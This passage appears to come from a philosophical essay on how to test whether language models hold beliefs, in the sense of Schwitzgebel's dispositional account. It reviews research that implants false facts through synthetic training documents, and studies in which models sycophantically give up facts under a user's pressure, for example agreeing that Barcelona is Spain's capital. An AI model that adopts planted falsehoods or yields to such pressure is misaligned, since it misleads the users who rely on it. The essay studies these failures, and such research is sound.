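- further training on 40,000 synthetic articles, textbook pages and other documents from an imaginary world in which the fact holds, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the true figure is 350 °F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Models given false facts through the system prompt or synthetic documents used them in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were blatantly false. The surgical edits often implanted one aspect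 or consequence of a false fact and left the rest unchanged.

That failure matters for the dispositional account because critics suspect that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that only repeats a claim from one that believes it. The surgical edits had produced something close to the first kind. The researchers also compared the models' internal states, but the tasks alone were enough to distinguish the surgical edits from the other two methods.

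Similar tasks are easy to devise for the running examples. A judge can ask the model for a program that sorts embassies by host city, and see which city it assigns to embassies in France. The judge can also ask the model to quickly check a student's table of proton numbers that contains an error in the row for cobalt.

Slocum and colleagues discarded replies that the judging model found ambiguous. Asked about events after the model's training data ended, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time and the retrained model about a fifth of the time, so the scores there describe only the answers the models gave. Discarding replies is reasonable for comparing methods, but the third condition for belief* counts professions of ignorance against a model, so a test for belief* that discards them loses some of the evidence.

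### Decisions as well as answers

If someone says a rope is sound but refuses to climb it, we have reason to doubt what they said. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for both a probability and a decision, then check whether the two fit together. One requirement is that a belief should sum up all the relevant information behind a decision. If the decision still helps to predict the truth when the stated probability is already known, the model acted on information that its report left out. Wilder, who worked on the study, says that strong models come close to meeting such conditions but do not fully meet them.

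Smolin and Wilder went on to ask whether one number per case could account for everything a model did with that case. They took 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. On each case the model answered sixteen prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to order the test. For every case the researchers inferred a hidden value z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

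logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) stretches probabilities over the whole number line. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make a "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, since without any such limit a single number could encode arbitrary behaviour.

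They then inferred z from some of a model's outputs and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the answer to a single direct request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the outputs combined.

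Some of the decisions were presented in three equivalent forms. A model might be told that it should act if the probability exceeds a third, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can take a bet that wins two points or loses one. A bet that wins r points or loses one gains points on average when the probability of winning is above 1 / (r + 1), so the threshold is a third in all three forms. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

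The sixteen outputs might move together without a shared belief, because they all respond to the same patient and a sicker patient might raise each of them separately. The experiment with separate stretches of reasoning partly answers this objection, because answers and decisions moved together even when the patient stayed the same. Reports made after one stretch of reasoning generally predicted the decisions made after that stretch better than reports made after another stretch did.

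The study covers single decisions about yes-or-no questions, based on opinions the models formed from the case they were given. As Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. But the method can also be applied to remembered facts. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table should accept a bet that wins two points if this is true and loses one if it is false. If it refuses, the judge has to explain why its choice doesn't match its probability. One possible explanation is that the model tends to refuse bets in general.

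### Pressure and new evidence

A model can fail Schwitzgebel's fifth condition, stability, by giving in to an insistent user who offers no evidence, or by overreacting or underreacting to real evidence.

Sokol and colleagues tested whether insistence could make language models give up five facts that seem as secure as any: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is not flat, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then followed a branching script of manoeuvres that offered no evidence about the fact. Some appealed to friendship, some raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and others used the model's earlier concessions against it. The model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. In some conversations,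 models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, and ended by accepting that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

Sokol and colleagues ran the script on eight models available in October 2025 and on eight successors available in February 2026. They found conversations that ended in capitulation across the models and the five facts, although some newer models held out for longer. In supplementary notes to an earlier version of the study, however, they reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five domains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so anyone judging one of those models should run the script again.

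The conversations in the study show that a model can be made to give in, but not how often ordinary users would manage it. Sokol and colleagues also set a higher standard than belief by looking for core beliefs, which people protect even when they cannot answer a challenge. They contrast these with everyday beliefs, such as that a friend still lives in Germany, which people readily give up when told otherwise. So a model could lack core beliefs and still have plenty of everyday ones.

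The finding still counts against the models to some extent. News that a friend has moved is evidence about where the friend lives, but being friends with a user is not evidence about the capital of Spain, and a belief should not give way to it. How much the finding counts depends on how much pressure the models needed before they yielded. Yielding after one sentimental remark would depart seriously from the profile, while yielding after long and expert persuasion would depart from it less.

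Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models would keep their implanted facts when challenged. They warned the model that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that presented the false fact as true, and they had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only from a system prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, except when the fact was blatantly false. So a belief* that depends on a prompt can guide a whole conversation, and the model may still abandon it when challenged.

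One of their retrained models is a clear in-between case. It used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

A test should vary the quality of the evidence it gives the model, since evidence varies in quality. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B questions the models could answer correctly, together with a false claim. A typical prompt said that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. While the model reasoned, the researchers repeatedly took its internal activations and had the model turn them into words. The score was how often the true answer appeared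 minus how often the false one did, so a positive score means the true answer appeared more often.

| What the prompt contained | Median score, Gemma | Median score, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
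| The false answer attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| An instruction to trust its own knowledge in a conflict | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| An instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models moved further towards the false answer when it came from an encyclopedia than when it came from Reddit, as they should. A user's bare assertion moved Gemma much further than a neutral mention did, though an unsupported assertion is weak evidence on a matter this settled. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then amplified the internal trace of whichever answer the model had not chosen. In 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, this shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction, though not necessarily enough to change the answer. What they call a belief is also only a trace of a word such as "Paris", not of a whole proposition. The design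 is the useful part for judging dispositions, because it varies the source and the instructions while keeping the question the same.

Two models can give the same answer now and respond quite differently to the next piece of evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses, where probability theory fixes the correct response. An observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias, and sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of

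p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and an observer who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. After one more head, the first should move to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and they call the number of observations it is worth the belief's weight. They measure the weight by adding new tosses and seeing how far the prediction moves.

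Researchers gave nine open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same evidence in two forms. One was a list of 64 coin tosses, and the other was a sentence stating how many were heads and how many tails. For an ideal observer, each is worth 64 observations. For the models, the list was worth between 20 and 53 and the summary between 9 and 151, and the largest did no better. In a closer test of six of the models, the researchers matched cases in which the list and the summary had produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen new tosses to each. In five of the six, the two estimates diverged. The wording of the question also changed how much the evidence counted. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B the coin's rate, new tosses did not shift its answer to one question but did shift its answer to another that should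 have had the same answer.

The summary regained weight when models reasoned in writing before they answered. Three of the open-weight models stated the counts in their reasoning, and they then treated 64 observations as worth 58 to 67, whether presented as a list or a summary. Among the commercial models that Li and colleagues could test only through their replies, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary about half to three-quarters of the weight of the list.

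Li and colleagues tested opinions about a coin that a model formed within one conversation, not facts it learned in training, such as the capital of France. But their method shows why matching answers cannot settle the fifth condition. To test that condition for Paris, a judge would give the model increasingly strong reports that the French government has moved, from a stranger's remark to several official announcements, and record when the model changes its answer. A model that never changes its answer would also fail the condition, because the official announcements would be new evidence.

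### Deciding which failures to excuse

Any long series of tests will include failures, and some will have an excuse. The judge can check an excuse by removing the supposed cause of the failure and seeing whether the rest of the profile returns.

A refusal that an operator has ordered is the simplest case. In other refusals, the model is really saying that it doesn't know the answer. A reply such as "I'm not sure which element that is" counts against the belief* about cobalt, however politely the model phrases it.

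Role play excuses a wrong answer if the answer stays inside the role. A model playing the novelist's hero may send his letters to the ministries in Lyon, as long as it names Paris as the capital when the user leaves the story to plan a real holiday. This excuse applies only if the question is what the weights or the default assistant believes, because Lyon is the right answer if the question is what the hero believes.

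Agreement with the user is harder to classify. According to Sokol and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with a user's stated position whether or not it is true, probably because raters preferred agreeable replies. One could compare such a model to stingy Joe, but Joe's denial of the beer affects only what he tells his guest. If a model concedes that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and later in the same conversation books an embassy appointment there, the concession has affected its plans too. The judge can then say that this conversation no longer has the belief* that Madrid is the capital, while the weights still have it if new conversations begin with the right answer. If the model concedes just as quickly in every new conversation, the fault is in the weights, because a disposition that gives way to any contradiction is not stable.

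Because tokens are chosen partly by chance, a model occasionally slips. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, about one reply in a hundred will begin with something else, even though the network has not changed. To allow for this, the judge can ask many times or set the program always to take the most probable token. Such slips should be rare and should not depend on what the question is about. If wrong answers about cobalt become common whenever the question uses the symbol Mn, chance does not explain them. An early slip can also lead to later errors, because the model has to continue from what it has already written. This may partly explain the reply that named iron first and cobalt at the end.

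Before running any tests, the judge should write down which excuses are acceptable and how to check for each one, to avoid excusing any bad result after the fact. The judge should also report the excused failures alongside the rest.

### A tally with invented numbers

Suppose a judge tests the weights of an imaginary model with 100 trials for each of the five conditions for belief*. Each cell below gives invented counts of passes, excused failures and unexcused failures, in that order.

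| Condition (shortened) | Paris is the capital of France | Cobalt is two places to the right of manganese |
|---|---|---|
| Gives P when asked | 98 / 2 / 0 | 81 / 3 / 16 |
| Brings in P where it is relevant | 95 / 1 / 4 | 44 / 0 / 56 |
| Does not deny P or plead ignorance | 97 / 3 / 0 | 74 / 2 / 24 |
| Draws the plain consequences | 93 / 0 / 7 | 59 / 0 / 41 |
| Stays stable without new evidence | 88 / 7 / 5 | 52 / 6 / 42 |

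The model clearly has the belief* about Paris. It does well on every condition, and its few failures do not form a pattern that would suggest it lacks the belief*. This holds whether or not the judge excuses the seven failures under pressure.

In Schwitzgebel's terms, cobalt is an in-between case, and a useful report would describe the mixed results. The model usually names cobalt when asked, but it brings up the position less than half the time when it would help, and it often misses what follows from the fact. Calling this a belief* would mislead anyone who expects the model to use the fact unprompted, while saying that the model has no belief* would lead them to expect fewer than the 81 correct answers it gave.

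The columns average 94.2 for Paris and 62 for cobalt, but averaging treats the five conditions as equally important, and the account gives no basis for that. It also doesn't define how many passes count as "consistently" or "frequently". Suppose the minimum were 80 on every condition. The 81 for direct questions about cobalt would just clear it, but with 100 trials, chance alone could move that figure by about eight points either way. More trials would reduce this error.

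The score also depends on which trials the judge includes, and running more trials would not change that. Suppose that half of the trials for stability used a mildly doubtful user and the other half a long campaign like those of Sokol and colleagues. For cobalt, the model passed 45 of the 50 mild trials and 7 of the 50 hard ones, for a score of 52. With only mild trials the score would have been about 90, and with only hard ones about 14, although the model's dispositions are the same in each case.

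Schwitzgebel's account does not determine which mixture of mild and hard trials is correct, so it does not determine a cutoff either. Which mixture to use depends on why someone wants to know. A teacher whose pupils will ask a question once and accept the answer has reason to count mostly mild trials. A company that runs a public chatbot, where some users will argue for hours, has reason to count the hard ones. The teacher and the company could study the same transcripts and disagree on whether the model believes* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, without either making a mistake.

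## Separating what is already believed from what can be worked out

A language model can name the element two places to the right of manganese even if nobody has asked it to before, because it can recall the order of the elements and count. It can also add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. If giving the right answer when asked were enough for belief, the model would already believe the result of every sum it can do.

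A dispositional belief is one a person already holds, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a question about it only brings it to mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a new belief when the question comes up. Schwitzgebel's example is the proposition that 112 is not divisible by 3. A number divides by 3 only if the sum of its digits does, and here the digits add up to 4. Anyone who knows the rule could have worked this out at any time, but few people believed it before doing the sum. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) cites Robert Audi, who wrote about the distinction in 1994.

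A direct question gets the same answer whether the respondent already believed it or worked it out when asked. Representationalists seem to have a simple explanation of the difference, that people have stored the proposition about Paris but not the one about 112. Schwitzgebel argues that this explanation fails even for human beings, and his reasons also apply to networks, where it is harder to say what storage would be.

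### Four commitments of strong representationalism

Schwitzgebel's target is what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, a view in the spirit of Fodor and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. He attributes four commitments to it:

- Presence: in standard cases, someone who believes P has a representation with the content P somewhere in the mind.
- Discreteness: that representation is either there or not there, apart from brief or rare borderline cases.
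- Kinematics: rational actions and inferences result from beliefs and desires that interact causally because of their specific contents.
- Specificity: particular stored representations do this causal work, as opposed to other, closely related ones.

Suppose a woman wants to visit the French parliament and books a train to Paris. On the representational view, "Paris is the capital of France" is represented in her mind (presence), fully rather than partly (discreteness). This representation combines with her desire to produce the booking (kinematics). There is also a fact about whether that representation or a neighbouring one, such as "the French government sits in Paris", led to the booking (specificity).

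### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Cynthia, sitting on the couch, wants a beer and gets up to fetch one. Perhaps she does so because she believes that there is beer in the fridge. But she also believes that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, and that there is beer where her roommate usually puts it. Schwitzgebel imagines nine features of the situation, such as location, brand and number, each with ten possible values. That gives 10⁹ propositions, or a billion. His argument, which he published as an excerpt from the 2026 chapter in his blog post *New Paper in Draft* (2023), runs roughly as follows:

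1. Cynthia believes all of these propositions, since she would affirm any of them without seeming to infer anything new.
2. If presence is true, she has a stored representation of each.
3. If kinematics and specificity are true, some exact subset of those representations made her stand up.
4. There is no fact about which exact subset it was.
5. So at least one of the commitments is false.

A billion representations have 2 to the power of a billion subsets, a number with about 300 million digits. Schwitzgebel thinks most people will see that the question of which subset is the right one has no answer, just as no single sentence states the exact cause of the First World War. His case does not rest on how hard the search would be. Suppose somebody explains that Cynthia got up because she believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel says it would be absurd to scan her brain and reply that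 this is wrong, because her reason was that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door.

A representationalist might reasonably reply that the scan refines the explanation without contradicting it. But that reply is hard to reconcile with specificity, the claim that one particular representation, rather than its neighbours, was responsible.

Another reply is that Cynthia has one rich representation, something like a map of her kitchen with the bottles marked on it, and that all billion sentences roughly describe it. Maps are an attractive model of belief partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from the coast, much as a person who changes one belief seems to change many others without effort.

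Schwitzgebel first objects that information can be present in a map without being believed. A map containing a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone ignorant of geometry could have the map without believing this. A very rich map would also not fit into working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently attending to. If Cynthia uses only part of the map, we again have to ask which part.

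It is also unclear how much the map covers. Cynthia believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that the kitchen table came from Ikea, and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles away. If each belief has its own map, there will again be a vast number of representations, and the same is true if the maps overlap. If everything is on one map, it represents her whole world and is active whenever she thinks. She could not then retrieve one belief and combine it with another, which is how representationalists explain inference.

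The argument's most questionable step is the one from believing a billion propositions to storing a billion representations. Representationalists had a way to block it long before Schwitzgebel described Cynthia.

### Core beliefs and tacit beliefs

Cynthia believes that there are four beers in her fridge. She also believes that there are fewer than 100, and presumably that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on without end. Nobody thinks she has stored infinitely many representations. From the late 1970s, representationalists such as Hartry Field and William Lycan discussed a distinction between core beliefs, which people store, and tacit beliefs, which they can quickly derive from what they store. Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She can derive the rest from that, given that Lucky Lager is a beer and the door is part of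 the fridge.

Schwitzgebel's argument from tacit belief is a dilemma for the representationalist. If believing P requires storing P, then Cynthia lacks nearly all the beliefs about beer that anyone would ascribe to her, since storing even 1% of them would take ten million representations for one small matter. If it is enough to store something from which P follows quickly, then anyone who knows the digit-sum rule already believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, along with countless other propositions they have never considered.

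Audi's distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it is different from the distinction between stored and derived contents. Cynthia can quickly derive both that there are fewer than 100 beers and that 112 is not divisible by 3, and she probably has neither stored. Yet she believes the first, and is only disposed to believe the second until she does the sum. Even with a complete list of what she has stored, we would not know which other propositions she believes.

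Schwitzgebel adds that if a person has any conflicting representations, the second option arguably makes them believe everything, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. This is less persuasive, because a representationalist can count only the steps that people actually take, and people who contradict themselves do not infer that the Moon is made of brass. But people do take the steps that lead to the conclusion about 112, so that example still counts against the representationalist.

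He also complains that no evidence supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs. Cynthia might have stored that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, both, or neither. In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) goes further, drawing on research in cognitive psychology to argue that if believing something requires a special relation to a representation of it, then people have no stored beliefs.

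### Beliefs that change gradually

The remaining argument in Schwitzgebel's 2026 chapter, the problem of indiscrete belief, challenges discreteness. If believing P consists in having a certain representation that is either present or absent, then people should gain and lose beliefs suddenly, with at most a short period of uncertainty.

Many beliefs change slowly, however. In *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999), Schwitzgebel argued that major steps in a child's development, such as coming to understand that other people can have false beliefs or that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them, are unlikely to happen in an instant. Children must therefore often spend time between understanding and failing to understand, which he thought researchers largely overlooked. Forgetting can be slow too. Over many years a person may lose the ability to recall an old acquaintance's name,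 and later the ability to recognise it. The representation may have disappeared at some moment without any sign in the person's behaviour, and if it never disappeared, its presence does not explain the change.

### Separate fragments and degrees of access

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, had already answered earlier versions of some of these arguments. They dislike the metaphor of a belief box because it suggests that a mind keeps all its beliefs in one place. On their view, people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. They cite David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because they were not all active together. Similarly, a mother who insists that her son does not smoke marijuana, but is suspicious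 when he comes home with red eyes, may have contradictory beliefs in different fragments, with her speech drawing on one and her suspicion on the other. She would then fully hold both beliefs, even though her overall pattern of behaviour looks in-between.

To explain gradual forgetting, they distinguish storage from access. A stored representation can be available to more or fewer mental systems, be easier or harder to retrieve, and have more or less influence on behaviour. A person can therefore gradually lose access to a name that remains stored unchanged. Tests of recall and recognition could show which kind of access had failed.

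This explains gradual forgetting without giving up discreteness, but it has a counterintuitive consequence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum equate what people literally believe with what they have stored, so a woman who can no longer produce or recognise a man's name would still believe it was his name if it remained in storage. They accept such results, and concede that any scientifically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". This concession also lets them answer the case of Cynthia. If she has stored only a few of the billion propositions, she literally believes only those, and only those could have caused her to go to the kitchen.

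Schwitzgebel's arguments rely on ordinary judgements about what people believe, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think science may overrule those judgements. Science often corrects everyday classifications, but to correct judgements about belief, scientists need a way to find out what people have stored.

### Whether stored answers come faster

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a test based on response times, since inferring something takes longer than activating a stored representation, all else being equal. A person who has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should confirm the first more quickly than the second. They admit that raw response times do not settle the matter. For example, remembering the password for a website you rarely visit may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, which you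 have probably never considered.

Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could separate core beliefs from tacit ones, because they also depend on how long people take to understand the sentence and on other things that make a response easier or harder. For example, people are generally quicker to compare numbers that are far apart, so they might confirm that the solar system has fewer than 127 planets faster than that it has fewer than nine, although they are more likely to have stored the second belief. Measuring activity in the brain areas associated with explicit inference would have similar problems.

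Researchers could avoid this with a controlled experiment that teaches one group an invented fact directly, teaches another group two premises from which it follows, and then times both groups on the same sentence. Everyone would read the same words, so a reliable delay in the second group would suggest that the inference took time. This would test the prediction, at least for groups of people and for facts whose source the researchers control.

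But that experiment would not show which beliefs about beer Cynthia has stored. Asking her about a proposition may cause her to store the answer, so researchers would get only one clean measurement for each proposition. A well-practised inference can also be faster than recalling an old memory, as the password example implies. And if the researchers did find a delay, a dispositionalist could accept it, since being quick to answer is itself a disposition.

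### What "stored" could mean in a network

Language models avoid one of these difficulties. A judge can ask the same weights a question a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, and the earlier conversations will not affect the later ones. Response times are little help, though, because an ordinary language model passes every input through the same layers. It takes about as long to compute the next token after "The capital of France is" as after an unfamiliar sum of the same length.

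A network computes every answer from the same weights, so the weights, which were the first guess at where it keeps its standing beliefs, resemble the single map of Cynthia's whole world, which would be active whenever she thought about anything. Reading through the weights will not produce a list of sentences to check for one about cobalt. Networks may still have specific representations, because activations differ from one question to the next and some of them may have specific contents. Whether they do is a question for experiments that intervene inside the network.

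Discreteness is doubtful here too, because training changes the weights in many small steps. The probability that a model assigns to "cobalt" could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over thousands of steps, with no single step at which the model acquired the fact.

The training text is a poor guide to which propositions a model has stored, just as what a person has been told is a poor guide to what they now believe. A model may retain nothing from a sentence it saw once, and it may reliably give an answer that no document contained.

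### Immediate answers and written reasoning

A more promising test is whether the model needs to reason in writing before it answers. Each step it writes becomes part of its input, like a person's notes during a long calculation. On this test, a model already believes P if it gives P at once, and is only disposed to believe P if it has to work it out in writing first. Anyone who can talk to the model can apply the test. It also gives plausible results for people, since most need a moment to calculate whether 112 is divisible by 3 and so would count as only disposed to believe the answer.

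The rule can count too much as belief. Two-thirds of whole numbers are not divisible by 3, so a model that always says "no" will usually be right unless the judge mixes in multiples of 3 such as 111 and 114. Even a model that immediately answers all of them correctly may have calculated the answers inside the network, without writing out any steps.

The rule can also exclude existing beliefs. Some people remember the seventh line of a poem but can recall it only by starting from the first. A model that writes a few sentences before giving an answer may be doing something similar. Developers also train some models to reason at length before they reply, so if such a model fails when told to answer in one word, the unusual instruction may be the cause.

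Finally, the rule makes belief depend on the size of the network. A network with more layers can do more processing before it produces its first word, so a larger model might "believe" a fact that a smaller one could only "work out", even if both always reached the right answer. People differ in the same way. Schwitzgebel allows that someone who often thinks about divisibility might already believe that 112 is not divisible by 3. An immediate answer is therefore some evidence that the model already had the belief, but it does not define the difference between believing a fact and working it out.

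### Why dispositionalists need a boundary too

On a simple dispositional theory, to believe P is to be disposed to agree with P when asked. This theory has the same problem as the theory of tacit belief. Anyone who can quickly work out the answer about 112 is disposed to give it, so the theory counts them as already believing it. Schwitzgebel cannot solve this by excluding every disposition that involves an inference, because his own profile for a belief includes drawing conclusions from it. He describes the border between believing and being disposed to believe as fuzzy, but he still needs to say roughly where it is.

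The rest of the dispositional profile helps separate belief from a disposition to believe. Suppose a woman who knows the digit-sum rule for divisibility by 3 reads that a teacher shared 112 sweets equally among three children. If she already believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, the story should strike her as wrong. If she is only disposed to believe it, she will probably read on, although she would find the mistake if asked to check. Schwitzgebel says dispositions concern what would happen across a range of normal conditions. Being questioned is only one of those conditions, and a belief should also make a difference when nobody asks.

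The equivalent test for a network is a task that requires the fact but doesn't ask about it, like those of Slocum and colleagues. A judge might ask a model to plan the seating for a dinner with 112 guests at three equal tables. If the model points out before it starts that 112 is not divisible by 3, it behaves as if it already believed this. If it plans three equal tables and admits the problem only when asked about the division, it was merely disposed to believe it.

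A model that works out cobalt's position each time it needs it can pass such tests, and so have the belief*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that the model does not literally believe the proposition, because it had stored nothing with that content. The two views could disagree about a great many of a model's correct answers, including nearly all of its arithmetic.

On a dispositional account, the boundary between what a model already believes and what it can work out is also a matter of degree. A model may overlook the problem with the tables when the user only wants a cheerful invitation, but notice it when the user mentions that the caterers need exact numbers. Schwitzgebel can call this an in-between case, while a representationalist who accepts discreteness has to say whether the representation is there. But Schwitzgebel still has to decide how strong a hint can be before it amounts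 to asking the question, and that will depend on the purpose of the judgement.

The imaginary model in the tally named cobalt in answer to 81 of 100 direct questions, but used cobalt's position in only 44 of the 100 cases where it was relevant. One would expect this gap if the model often works out the position only when asked. The judge could check by repeating the direct questions and asking for one-word answers. If the score fell to 50, the model probably relied on writing out the elements for many of its earlier correct answers, and "disposed to believe*" would describe those cases better than "believes*". If the score stayed near 81, the judge would need another explanation for why the model so often fails to use a fact it can give at once.

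## Checking whether the model draws inferences systematically

A model may answer "cobalt" when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, but fail to use that fact elsewhere because the model can produce it only in response to this form of question. A person who believes the fact can also say which element is two places to the left of cobalt. Anyone testing the model for belief therefore has to ask about related propositions too. Representationalists expect the results to support their view, since they have long argued that only a mind whose representations have parts could pass such tests reliably.

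### Why one thought brings others with it

Jerry Fodor made this argument in 1988 with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, begin with language. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, yet have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this pattern systematicity, and they explain it by the fact that both sentences consist of the same words, arranged by the same grammar. (Vocabulary is different, as they admit, because a learner can pick up "cat" without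 "deciduous conifer".)

Fodor and Pylyshyn then argue that thought is systematic in the same way as language. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If thinking something means having a mental representation of it, the two representations must share their parts, as the two sentences do. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, and would bet against finding one that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

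This part of the argument concerns what a thinker can think rather than what the thinker believes. Anyone who can think that Paris is the capital of France can also think that France is the capital of Paris, but nobody believes that. A model could therefore be perfectly systematic in this sense and have few beliefs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about inference bears more directly on belief. People conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and they do the same when the sentence lists three or four names. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that no mind draws this conclusion from two names and from four but not from three. If the representations have parts, a single operation that detaches one name from the list handles every case. They also give the example that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris.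 This inference works only if "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises. Similarly, iron comes straight after manganese and cobalt straight after iron, and anyone who infers from this that cobalt comes two places after manganese must treat "straight after" as one relation.

In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, one unit might stand for "P and Q" and another for "P and Q and R". Nothing in such a design links the two units, so a network could infer P from one and not the other. Which inferences it draws could even depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it learned the premises. They accepted that a network could be systematic, but argued that nothing would make it so and that gaps should therefore be normal. A network could avoid the gaps by implementing a system of sentence-like representations, but then those representations would explain its thinking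 and the network would only be the hardware. Millière and Buckner describe how the success of language models has revived this dilemma.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum extend the argument from thoughts to attitudes. Anyone who can believe that it will rain can also doubt it, hope for it or want it. This is easy to explain if each attitude is a different relation to the same representation. They also draw a parallel, which Fodor discussed, between what people can say and what they can believe. It seems that any type of belief could be expressed in some sentence, which we would also expect if thoughts have the structure of language.

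### Whether a dispositional profile leaves inference out

Schwitzgebel includes drawing the obvious conclusions in the dispositional profile of a belief, so his account covers how one belief leads to another. The objection that a list of dispositions cannot include this has some force only against theories that count nothing but outward behaviour. To meet four of the five conditions for belief*, a model must use the proposition beyond answering a direct question, and the fourth condition is explicitly about the proposition's consequences. A model that names cobalt but never draws a conclusion from cobalt's position already falls short by the dispositionalist's own standard.

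Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not dispute that the profile includes inference, but they argue that this commits the dispositionalist to more than he admits, because inference is a causal process. Believing P, and believing that if P then Q, together cause a person to believe Q. Dispositions do not cause anything by themselves. A fragile glass does not break until something strikes it, and they say the corresponding event in the mind is the activation of a representation.

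A dispositionalist can accept that inference has a cause inside the believer. On this view, a person who fits the dispositional profile for believing P and the profile for believing "if P then Q" will tend to come to fit the profile for believing Q, and psychology has to find out how. Inference is then more than a coincidence, but the account leaves open why anyone has tendencies that fit together in this way.

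### Why the dispositions occur together

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that Schwitzgebel never explains why any belief has the profile it does. Their best example comes from a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People who had to make a pile of clubs and spades worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions describe the same cards. On the representationalist explanation, the second group's belief about the task contains two negations, so when these people see a spade, they have to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they can place it. A dispositionalist could say that part of believing the second instruction is being disposed to sort slowly, but that only restates the result.

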